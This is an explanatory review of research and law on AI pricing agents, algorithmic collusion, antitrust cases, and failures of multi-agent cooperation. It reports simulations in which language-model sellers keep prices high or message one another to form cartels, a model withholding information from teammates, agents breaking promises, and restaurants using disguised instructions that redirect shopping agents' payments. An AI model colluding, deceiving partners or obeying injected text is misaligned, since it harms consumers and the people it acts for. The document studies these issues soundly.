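The firm that deploys an agent chooses what information the agent gets and how often it acts. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) showed that these choices can determine whether the same model prices like a cartel or a competitor. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Each unit cost the seller 0.10, customers would pay up to 0.36, and competitive prices lay between 0.10 and about 0.13.

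In one set-up, modelled on Fish and colleagues' experiment, agents read the raw record of recent rounds, including their rival's prices, and post a new price every round. Two such agents kept prices so high that customers got only 15% of the possible gains from trade. In the other set-up, agents read a summary of how each of their own prices has performed and cannot see their rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 rounds, they set the probability that a program will pick each price. When two of these agents competed, prices fell close to cost and customers got 95% of the gains.

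Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time in the milder market that Fish and colleagues had used. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when agents were asked for odds instead of a single price. Either hiding the rival's prices or replacing the raw record with a summary roughly halved the rise above the competitive price. Doing both lowered it further, and the complete summary set-up reduced it to 13% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Single runs varied widely, so the ranking of these effects is more reliable than their exact sizes.

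The agents' notes suggest why. Agents with raw records and visible rival prices discussed the rival in 96–99% of their notes, compared with 3–6% for agents with summaries and hidden prices. An agent that watches its rival can reason that undercutting today will lower the rival's price tomorrow, and may give up a sale to prevent that. An agent with summaries and hidden prices finds only that it often sold nothing at high prices, because the rival happened to be cheaper, so it shifts towards lower prices. Its rival does the same, and both prices gradually fall.

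When the two types competed, the high price persisted but profits were unequal. In these contests the summary agent also acted every round. In a run where the price-watching agent could see its rival's prices, it ended up charging the maximum of 0.36 every round. The summary agent matched that price two thirds of the time and undercut it by one step otherwise, taking the whole market in those rounds and 66% of the profit overall. The price-watching agent never retaliated. In a run where the summary agent could not see its rival's prices, prices cycled repeatedly between high and low. The average price fell to 0.26, but the summary agent still took 71% of the profit. Hiding prices therefore does not guarantee competition when one seller keeps returning to a high price. Each result comes from a single run, so another run could end differently.

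Most standard learning algorithms, which adjust prices by fixed rules as results come in, became competitive in the same market, but many took a long time. Bichler and colleagues paired seven of them in every combination for ten million rounds, and 25 of the 28 pairings ended with prices near cost. Pairs that learned only from their own profits typically needed 600,000 rounds to get there. Summary agents exploited this slowness by undercutting four such algorithms, and earned 71–72% of combined profit over 2,000 rounds. A firm may therefore have good reason to buy a language-model agent even if the agent never colludes. Price-watching agents did less well against algorithms that also used the rival's prices. One of these algorithms stayed just below the agent's high price and took 71% of the profit.

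Prices also stayed low when Keppo and colleagues paired a language-model agent with a Q-learner. The two never settled on a stable price, and prices ended 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% above when it continued.

### When model families meet

Competing shops may well use models from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four sellers and the cheapest models from four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, all with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Lee ran every market 20 times for 200 rounds and measured the same profit gain as in the Q-learning experiments. With all four sellers using the same model, the results were:

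| Model | Average opening price | Average final price | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.50 | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 3.00 | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | 1.87 | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |

The figure for GPT is negative because its agents drifted to prices so high that they lost most of their customers, not because they competed fiercely. They followed one another's prices, with no sign in their notes that they were calculating profits. GPT-5.2 behaved quite differently in Fish and colleagues' study, so this result probably reflects the use of a very small model with minimal reasoning more than it reflects OpenAI's models in general.

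Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached a profit gain of 92%, higher than either model on its own. Pairing two DeepSeek sellers with two Gemini sellers also raised the gain, to 73%. Gemini always opened at a price of 3.00. Sellers then lowered their prices for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped, so markets that opened at higher prices usually ended at higher prices. With one seller of each model, the gain was only 2%, and half of the runs ended near the competitive level. The evidence for the effect of any particular mixture is statistically weak after Lee corrects for testing seven of them.

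The profit ranking is much firmer. In every pairing, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Gemini pulled prices up but earned less than DeepSeek and Claude, which priced just below it. In the Gemini and DeepSeek market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and the lower price gave DeepSeek a profit gain of 87%, against 59% for Gemini. The gap lasted because Gemini rarely cut its price in response. After round 30, its agents answered a new undercut with a cut of their own only 22% of the time, and Claude's did so only 18% of the time. Economists call this pattern price leadership, in which one firm keeps the price up and its followers make more of the sales.

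### Agents that can talk

The sellers described so far had to guess one another's intentions from prices. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post by lechmazur on the forum LessWrong, describes a simulated auction in which sellers could message one another. Three buyers and three sellers, all language-model agents, traded over eight rounds with instructions to maximise their own total profit. Buyers submitted bids and sellers submitted asking prices without seeing anyone else's, and matched pairs traded at the midpoint between the bid and the asking price. The agents' instructions included no suggestions for how to use the messages.

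Sellers running on each of the thirteen models used messages to one another to agree on minimum prices or take turns winning. "Let's rotate who gets the high bid," one Grok 4 agent wrote to the others. A separate copy of OpenAI's o3 read the logs and scored each agent's conduct from 0 to 10 for illegality. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. When sellers could not message one another, some made deals with buyers instead. One DeepSeek R1 seller offered to ask for 14 if the buyer bid 50, which made both likely to find a match and fixed their trade at the midpoint, 32. Such a deal shuts out other traders, though it doesn't necessarily raise the price.

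This is explicit collusion, in which sellers communicate and agree on what to charge. In tacit collusion, each seller has to work out from past prices what its rivals will accept and what would provoke them. Talking removes most of that guesswork, which seemed to stop Keppo and colleagues' five sellers from colluding. It also leaves messages that an investigator can read. Neves and Bussmann, writing in Stanford Computational Antitrust, found that language-model sellers priced above the competitive level without talking, and that communication amplified the behaviour.

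The auction shows that agents will propose cartels without encouragement, but it doesn't show how much damage the cartels do, because the scores measure conduct rather than the rise in prices. The scores also come from one of the models tested. The instructions described each agent as "solely" an execution algorithm and left risk checks to another system, which may have made the agents less cautious about breaking the law.

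### Do the high prices last?

In *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, Bagaria, Wai and colleagues at the consultancy Keystone repeated the two-seller experiment with the profit prompt and found no lasting collusion. They used two later OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and ran each pair for 3,000 rounds instead of 300. Prices eventually fell to the competitive level in most of the 16 runs. The researchers suggest that smarter models respond to a rival faster, so competition drives prices down sooner.

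The later result with GPT-5.2 counts against that explanation, since a much stronger model still kept prices high. The longer runs are a better explanation. Agents using o3-mini needed 500 to 700 rounds to reach the competitive price, and Fish and colleagues' experiment would have ended before then. Keppo and colleagues stopped a run once prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, so they would also have missed a later decline. However, a third of Lee's Gemini sellers and two fifths of the Claude sellers never changed their price after round 30, so more time seems unlikely to have lowered those prices.

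The GPT-4o runs are weaker evidence than the o3-mini runs. When GPT-4o was alone in a market, it found the monopoly price only a third of the time, and with a rival it sometimes failed to reach the competitive price even after 3,000 rounds. Fish and colleagues had chosen GPT-4 because it did well in the solo test. The o3-mini agents passed that test every time, so their eight runs are a real counterexample, though a small one. How reassuring these runs are depends on how often a shop changes its prices. Customers overpay for 500 to 700 rounds, which take three to four weeks if prices change hourly and 16 to 23 months if they change daily.

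### Entry, customers and owners

These experiments fix the number of sellers in advance. In a real market, high profits attract new sellers, and an entrant can use a different model or a simple rule to undercut everyone. The results with unequal sellers suggest that such an entrant could lower prices considerably. They don't show how quickly one would arrive, or whether the existing agents would cut prices to drive it out.

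A formula simulates the customers, who respond to the current price but never wait for a sale, resent a shop that overcharged them last month, or send a shopping agent to look elsewhere. The sellers also face few of the complications of a real business, such as running out of stock or pricing thousands of products at once.

The experiments also leave out the agents' owners, who would probably correct some failures much sooner than others. In 4 of Lee's 20 all-Gemini runs, prices froze at 3.00, where only about 7% of customers buy anything, compared with 98% at the competitive price. The agents described this as a stable, cooperative outcome. An owner would notice the lost sales within days, but one whose agent was earning a monopolist's profit would not have that reason to step in. Even a supervisor who wants lower prices may not get them. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez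 found that the power to veto prices brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level but left GPT-5.4 mini's above it.

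## Has automated pricing raised prices in real markets, and does the law reach it?

Researchers can know the competitive price in a simulation, but nobody knows it in a real market. A seller that installs pricing software may charge more because the software weakened competition, because it predicts demand well, because costs rose or because a new manager took over. The first field study to separate these causes used prices from every petrol station in Germany.

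### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017, but no public record showed which stations bought it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station priced. In a earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) explain that they tracked how many times a day a station changed its price, the average size of the change, and how quickly the station reacted when a rival changed its price. For each measure, they tested every period in a long window as a possible turning point and kept the one where the pricing before and after differed most. They counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the three measures shifted within eight weeks of each other. About 30% of stations passed this test, and most of the shifts fell in mid-2017, just after the software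 came on the market.

Comparing the profits of adopters and other stations would still mislead. An unusually able manager might both buy the software and earn high margins, which would make the software look more profitable than it is. A station might also buy it because a new competitor was reducing its margins, which would hide the benefit. Assad and colleagues therefore needed an instrument, which is something that makes a station more likely to adopt but has no other effect on its margins. They chose the brand headquarters' decision to favour the software. A brand that favours it offers its stations support, subsidies or training, and makes that decision for the whole chain rather than because of conditions at one station. Headquarters' decisions were not public either, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted.

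Margins rose only at stations that had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted automated pricing. Estimates of the increase differ slightly between drafts of the study. The 2020 draft estimates 12% for adopters overall and nearly 30%, or 3.4 cents a litre, in two-station markets where both adopted. That adds €1.70 to the price of filling a 50-litre tank. A working paper listed under Assad's name gives 9% for stations with competitors and 28% for the two-station markets.

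Stations without competitors are the most useful comparison, because software that predicts demand better or follows wholesale prices more closely should raise their margins too. Their average margins did not change, and neither did those in two-station markets where only one station adopted the software. The two-station result fits the theory of punishment, because a person who still sets prices by hand may be slow to respond to a rival's price cut. But prices can also rise without punishment, so the pattern alone does not prove collusion in the narrow sense.

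Margins began to rise only about a year after adoption. Assad and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to collude, because margins should have risen at once if the programs were simply bad at competing. The delay has other possible explanations, though. Station owners can set a minimum price or a target market share in the software, and they may have changed those settings, or overridden the program less often, as they came to trust it.

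The instrument also has a weakness, because a brand that introduced the software might have changed its pricing policy in other ways in the same year. Margins did not rise at isolated stations, as they would have if the brand had decided to charge more everywhere. But a policy of avoiding price wars would have raised margins only at stations with rivals, and would look just like an effect of the software.

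It also matters who supplied the programs, because the law treats programs that learned separately very differently from those that drew on a common pool of private data. The Danish company a2i Systems offered its Pricecast Fuel software to several brands in Germany, so two competing stations may have bought the same product. Assad and colleagues had no direct evidence that any supplier or brand broke competition law.

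### Why American law requires an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp explains that each of those words implies an agreement between at least two independent parties. The same high price can therefore be criminal or lawful, depending on whether the sellers agreed on it.

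Rivals that agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement clearly break the law. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, wrote that hotels would "undoubtedly" break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow a third party's price recommendations. The agreement doesn't have to be binding. In 1960 the same court upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association that had circulated a price list, even though dealers were free to charge other prices. Price fixing is unlawful in itself, so a plaintiff who proves the agreement doesn't have to prove that it harmed the market.

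Rivals may instead all use the same supplier and never speak to one another. Lawyers call this hub and spoke. The supplier is the hub, its contracts with the sellers are the spokes, and any understanding among the sellers is the rim. Hovenkamp distinguishes two versions. If the supplier only collects the sellers' data and returns summaries, this is an exchange of information, which is often lawful and can help a market work. If each seller also commits to charging the supplier's recommended price, this is price fixing, even though the sellers committed to the supplier rather than to one another.

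Agents that reach high prices independently fall largely outside Section 1. Suppose the two television shops buy different pricing agents, tell them to maximize profit, and share nothing. If both agents settle on $600, neither shop has agreed to anything. Each has only watched its rival and acted in its own interest, which courts call conscious parallelism and permit. The economist Tibor Scitovsky predicted in 1941 that firms that learn from experience "sooner or later ... will act as though in combination with one another".

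Courts have a practical reason for drawing the line there. To forbid conscious parallelism, a judge would have to order shops to ignore their rivals' prices, but shops also need to see those prices to undercut them. The Ninth Circuit similarly wrote that antitrust law does not require a business "to turn a blind eye to information" that its competitors have too. The legal definition of collusion is therefore almost the reverse of the economic one, since courts look for an agreement and do not require punishment. The Q-learning programs that punished every price cut would probably have been legal.

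The law is harder to apply when agents message each other. The sellers in the simulated auction wrote to one another about minimum prices, which looks like an agreement, but an owner might never read such messages. Hovenkamp ties liability to what the human participants agreed to do. On that view, an owner who only told an agent to maximise profit might escape liability, unless a court treats the agent's promises as the owner's.

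### RealPage and the landlords

The largest American dispute over pricing software concerns rents. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend rents to landlords. Renters sued it in October 2022, and *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners* (Kully and Kadoura, 2026) calls theirs the first case to allege collusion by algorithm. The federal government and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants the following January.

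The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), a court filing, describes how the government believes the system worked. Every day, landlords' management software sent RealPage their rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. RealPage's programs used each landlord's records and those of its competitors to recommend rents. A landlord deciding whether to offer a free month could therefore get advice that reflected how many flats a competitor expected to have empty, which no public listing would show.

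The government legally claimed that the landlords unlawfully shared confidential information, and that each landlord agreed with RealPage to align its pricing with its competitors' by using the product as designed. Neither claim depends on the landlords agreeing with one another on a particular rent. But the Justice Department also alleged that the landlords discussed rents, pricing strategies and software settings with one another, and that the software had features designed to limit rent cuts. This alleged conduct is very different from that of agents that learn to keep prices high on their own.

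RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement on 24 November 2025. According to the Justice Department, its software would no longer use competitors' private data to calculate rents, and RealPage could train its models on private data only if the data were at least 12 months old. The company would also have to remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts, stop collecting sensitive information through market surveys, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, Newsday reported.

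The Justice Department also reached settlements with four landlords: Cortland, Greystar, LivCor and, in July 2026, Willow Bridge. A judge approved the Greystar settlement on 2 March (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026). Greystar, the country's largest landlord, had separately agreed to pay nine states $7 million (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7 Million Settlement with Greystar*, 2025), or about $7 for each of the nearly 950,000 homes it manages. LivCor settled with nine states for the same amount (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026).

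Private claims have cost landlords far more. One group of settlements with renters totaled $141 million, according to Fortune's *America's landlords settle claim they used rent-setting algorithms to gouge consumers nationwide* (2025), and CRE Daily's *RealPage Landlords Settle Rent-Fixing Claims for $218M* describes a filing covering 11 landlords. Kelley Drye's *State AGs Continue Actions Against “RealPage Landlords,” Multistate Settles for $7 Million* reports that Kentucky, Maryland and New Jersey asked the court to deny or delay preliminary approval of a private settlement until they had more information. The litigation was continuing in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that a federal court allowed a group of states to pursue their case against RealPage and three landlords, and that the District of Columbia won further settlements in its own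 case.

None of these settlements establishes how much the software raised rents. A landlord may pay to avoid a trial even if it expects to win, and those in the $141 million settlement denied wrongdoing. How much the new terms will lower rents is also uncertain. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the government told the court its settlement with RealPage fully resolves the problem, despite criticism from a group that favours tougher enforcement. The ban on current private data should help, because a landlord will find it harder to tell whether a competitor is about to cut its rents. But the ban doesn't cover advertised rents, and language-model sellers in simulations kept prices high while seeing only each other's public prices.

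### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Two federal appeals courts have considered whether hotels broke the law by using pricing software from the company Cendyn. Each court asked only whether the guests' complaint, if true, described a violation, and heard no evidence.

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| **Case** | *Gibson v. Cendyn* | *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars* |
| **Court and date** | Ninth Circuit, 15 August 2025 | Third Circuit, 29 July 2026 |
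| **Argument on appeal** | Separate licences from one supplier together raised prices | The hotels agreed to fix prices through the supplier |
| **Private data** | No allegation that one hotel's data affected another's prices | Software allegedly combined the hotels' current prices and occupancy |
| **Recommendations** | Accepted 90% of the time, according to Cendyn's marketing; not compulsory | Accepted about 90% of the time; hotels allegedly received scores for how often they overrode them |
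| **Result** | Case dismissed | Case can continue |

In the Las Vegas case, the guests had alleged a hub-and-spoke agreement but abandoned that claim on appeal. Their remaining argument was that a set of ordinary software licences could break the law because room prices rose afterwards. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, comparing Cendyn to a tax adviser, who may affect a hotel's profits without limiting how it competes. It added that hotels may follow recommendations often because they trust them. The judges noted that their analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information. They also left open whether a firm restrains trade by independently giving a third party binding control over its prices, which could matter a great deal for agents that set prices without human approval.

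The Third Circuit let the Atlantic City guests' hub-and-spoke claim proceed. The guests alleged that each hotel gave the software current private data, knew that its competitors did the same, and could override a recommendation only in "need and extreme circumstances". According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the court ruled that these allegations could support a finding that the hotels had conspired. The court stressed that using pricing algorithms is not unlawful in itself, and it made no finding about how this one works. *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026) reports that the judges also borrowed a comparison from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission. If a person is not allowed to collect every firm's secret pricing strategy and then tell each firm what to charge, an algorithm may not be allowed to either.

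The Third Circuit gave particular weight to the allegation that room rates rose together while occupancy fell. Hotels with empty rooms normally cut prices, and the judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for the failure to do so. Better pricing is another possible explanation, because a hotel that had been charging too little would raise its rates and accept more empty rooms even if it had no competitors. The Las Vegas guests had argued that the software made hotels aim for profit instead of full occupancy, and the Ninth Circuit answered that a firm is supposed to maximise profit. A comparison like the German one would help distinguish better pricing from collusion. Better pricing would be the likelier cause if hotels without nearby rivals also raised their rates after buying the software, while the case for collusion would be stronger if only hotels with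 rivals did.

Lawyers disagree about how far the rulings conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict that could lead to Supreme Court review. Arnold & Porter consider the rulings largely reconcilable, because the Third Circuit relied on allegations that the Ninth Circuit had found missing. Arnold & Porter's reading of the legal rule is the better one, although the Third Circuit was clearly more suspicious of the software. The trial judge in the Atlantic City case had found that the same complaint never clearly alleged any pooling of data. Kully and Kadoura therefore expect the Third Circuit's ruling to make such cases easier to bring, even though plaintiffs still have to allege that the supplier pooled private data. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Las Vegas case in April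 2026, three months before the Third Circuit ruled.

### Is a new law needed?

The Justice Department holds that existing law is enough. In September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, department official Daniel Glad advised companies to know what data go into their pricing tools, where the results go, and whether the tools pool competitors' private information. Glad also pointed out that a criminal case requires proof of an agreement beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than the one the hotel guests met.

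Others want courts to read the existing law more broadly. The *Amicus Brief* that the Open Markets Institute, a campaign group, filed in the Atlantic City case argues that courts should ask whether competitors centralised their decisions, and should not require pooled data. It and a second brief warned that AI would let cartels escape the law unless courts looked at the effect on prices instead of looking for human conduct, according to Mealey's *Hotel Pricing Amici Warn Antitrust Law Must Keep Up With AI* (2025). A test of centralised decisions would cover a supplier that sets prices for a whole town, but not two shops whose agents come from different suppliers.

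In 2025 California amended its antitrust law to prohibit distributing a shared pricing algorithm while coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends. Hovenkamp thinks the amendment would have changed the result in the Las Vegas case, but that is doubtful because the complaint did not allege that the hotels had to accept the recommendations. The statute has already been used in a dispute over software that takes data from competing petrol stations and can send new prices directly to the pumps. Philadelphia and San Francisco have gone further and restricted or banned rent-setting software, according to CRE Daily.

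Competing shops are likely to share suppliers more often as they replace specialised software with general AI agents, because a few companies supply most of those agents. The Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, reported in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. Under the American rulings, sharing a supplier is lawful by itself, but it could become unlawful if the supplier used one shop's private sales data to advise another. When the authority wrote its opinion, AI agents in France could already recommend products to shoppers but could not yet complete purchases.

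The case for a new law is strongest for independent agents, because bans on pooling data or on coercion would not affect them. The main argument against such a law is that nobody has found a good way to define the offence. A limit on prices would also catch a shop that charges more because its product is better, and a ban on threats would miss algorithms that can raise prices without making them. There is also little evidence of how often independent agents raise prices outside simulations. The German stations are the best candidate for a real example, but existing law may already cover them if both stations in a market bought software that pooled their private data. A competition authority could check this by asking the stations which product they bought and what data it used.

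## How do AI agents fail when they trade or share resources?

Agents can fail together even when they have the same goal, as the models trained on American and Indian driving rules did when they blocked an ambulance. Both rules are sound, but each works only if both drivers follow it. Suppose two cars are ahead of an ambulance on a two-lane street. If both pull to the same side, one lane is free, but if one pulls right and the other left, both lanes are blocked. Either driver could fix this by switching sides, but if both switch at once, they block the road again.

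Hammond and colleagues contrast such problems with two-player contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In those contests, a developer can prepare a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does, but no strategy can do this when success depends on matching a partner's choice.

Newer agents could often solve the driving problem by talking. One announces a side and the other follows, since neither gains by lying. That still leaves cases where they have to decide too quickly to talk first.

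### When helping costs nothing

Some agents with a common goal fail even when they have plenty of time to talk. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, told ten copies of a model to maximise the group's total revenue. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Agents could request and send pieces for free, and a sender kept its own copy. A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by requesting everything it lacked, sending everything others requested and submitting finished tasks immediately. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% of that number, OpenAI's o3-mini 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%.

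To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When a program made the requests and o3 decided whether to answer, o3 reached 15%. They conclude that o3 withheld information, and they found strategic reasons for withholding in the weaker performers' private notes. The cause is less clear for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in ordinary runs but whose score fell from 50% to 17% when the program made the requests. The program asks every agent that holds a missing piece, so the high number of requests may explain part of the drop.

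Across the eight models, general ability did not predict the group's score, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link, and all of them date from 2025 or earlier. Two simple remedies helped. A small bonus for sharing improved the results of models that withheld information, and step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the output of models that struggled with the tasks.

### Fishing from a shared lake

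Shared resources add a conflict of interest. Suppose five fishers use a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. If each fisher catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and the lake fills up again, so each can catch 120 tons a year. If one fisher takes 20 tons instead, the remaining 40 tons grow to only 80, and the group must cut its next catch from 50 tons to 30 to refill the lake. If all five share the cut equally, each gives up 4 tons. The greedy fisher still gains 6 tons, but the group as a whole loses 10. If all five take 20 tons, they empty the lake in a month and end the year with 20 tons each instead of 120.

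*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a test in which five copies of a language model share a lake, a pasture or a river. Agents privately chose how much to take, then saw what everyone had taken and discussed it. Many of the 15 models emptied the lake in the first month. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for twelve months in 53% of runs, and in 33% when a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined the group. Discussion reduced overuse by 21%. Agents also kept the resource going longer when they were told to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, which suggests that poor foresight caused much of the failure.

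Newer models do better when fish are plentiful. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a version in which each agent needs 7 tons a round to survive, so five agents need 35 of the 50 tons they can sustainably catch. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini kept all five agents alive for twelve rounds in every run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in three of five runs, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which overfished every round, did so in none. Across all eight models, 52.5% of groups survived intact. When agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, 75% did, and two Mistral models accounted for nine of the ten remaining failures. The benefit of the laws is uncertain because it is not statistically significant once Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons.

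Most of this progress disappeared when resources became scarce. In a second version, the lake gradually shrinks until it can supply only 32.5 tons a round. The early surplus is just large enough to cover the later shortage, but only 5% of groups survived intact, whether or not they had laws.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar threshold with a shared store of electricity. Four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3) each had to keep their own supply running and could not communicate. They preserved the store as long as its fastest rate of renewal covered their demand. When demand was 10% or 20% above that rate, they ran the store down, although they could have cut some of their own use.

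This was not in the agents' individual interest either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish users would have preserved the store if they valued the next round's service at 95% of the current round's. So the agents failed because they were short-sighted, and better planning could fix that without changing their incentives.

### Buyers that take the first offer

In a market, other participants can profit from an agent's mistakes. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which 100 assistant agents bought meals from 300 restaurant agents. Each customer wanted one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. Assistants could search, message restaurants, receive offers and pay. A meal that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the dishes, and any other meal was worth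 nothing, so a careless assistant could lose its customer money.

When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made nearly optimal purchases. With an ordinary text search, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason very little), and only 4% with GPT-4o.

This is partly because assistants rarely compared offers. They accepted the first offer 60–100% of the time, giving first offers a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later ones. Taking the first offer does no harm if the others are no better, but when every assistant does it, restaurants gain more from answering quickly than from lowering prices.

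Bansal and colleagues also let restaurants cheat by using fake awards, invented reviews and text disguised as instructions to the assistant. The fake instructions often led GPT-4o and some smaller models to send all their payments to the cheating restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick, but in some conditions it accepted the first offer every time, so resistance to deception doesn't guarantee that a model will shop well.

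A platform and its sellers can learn to exploit such habits without communicating. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated one platform, six sellers and a buying agent. The platform chose how much its rankings depended on product quality and how much on what sellers paid for a good position. Sellers chose how much to pay and how heavily to slant their descriptions. Both learned by trial and error, using Q-learning. The buyer was a formula rather than a language model, and it weighed quality against price, then added points for a high position, a badge or a slanted description.

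Affonso measured the buyer's benefit as the quality of the product minus its price. When only the platform learned, the benefit fell by 27%. When only the sellers learned and the platform ranked by quality, it rose by about 10%, because the sellers with the best products had the most money to spend on descriptions. When both sides learned, the benefit fell by 37%, compared with about 17% if the two separate effects are added together. The loss was larger because weak sellers could now buy the top positions, where slanted descriptions worked best. Affonso calls this tacit collusion, but it is not collusion in the sense used for prices, because neither side punishes the other.

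The size of the loss depends on how biased real shopping agents are. A preference for products near the top of the page alone cost the buyer 29%. Affonso based the strength of this preference on tests such as *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), where Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of the page 77% of the time. But Bansal and colleagues found that leading models chose each of three identical restaurants about equally often, whatever their order in the search results. The 37% figure therefore applies to a strongly biased buyer, and many agents may be less biased. A platform might gain more by controlling whose offer arrives first, which would exploit agents' habit of taking the first offer.

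### Trials with real goods and money

In 2025 Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock and set prices, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling metal cubes far below cost.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, run with Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, in which weeks with losses largely disappeared. The agent, Claudius, could now see what each item had cost and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic considers this checking rule one of the most effective changes. The employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, so it is unclear how much the newer models contributed to the better results.

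Giving Claudius a second agent as its manager did little to help. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions months later at a price fixed now, neither agent objected, and another employee had to point out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Anthropic attributes the manager's blind spots to its running on the same model as Claudius.

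In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded with one another on behalf of 69 employees. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person's agent then had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human approval. The employees then met to exchange the goods, and one received a snowboard identical to one they already owned.

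All the agents in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In two parallel markets, where no goods changed hands, each agent had a 50% chance of running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The median price was $12. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Instructions to bargain hard made no measurable difference.

The employees did not notice the gap. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Better models won't necessarily close such a gap, because it depends on how good each agent is compared with the one it trades with. People who can't tell that their agent is losing them money also have little reason to replace it.

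### Conflicts that better models may not solve

Communication helps two drivers agree on which side of the road to use because neither gains by lying, but it is less useful when interests conflict. Suppose five players have five tokens each and can put any number into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. Each token in the pool returns 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.3 to the player who contributed it. Each player therefore does best by promising to contribute, hoping the others will, and then keeping everything. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), which includes this game, found that leading models easily break public promises for their own gain. Better communication could also do harm if agents used hidden messages to coordinate against the people they work for.

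In Rehm's harshest lake, the sustainable catch falls to 28 tons, enough for four agents, so even with foresight, someone has to leave or starve unless the group has savings from elsewhere. Only 2.5% of groups that could pass laws avoided starvation entirely. Across all three lakes, agents often proposed laws to expel members, but they passed just 1.6% of those whose preview named who would go. In a separate test, the same kind of law passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent to be expelled, and 55% when the expulsion would come later and the ballot named nobody.

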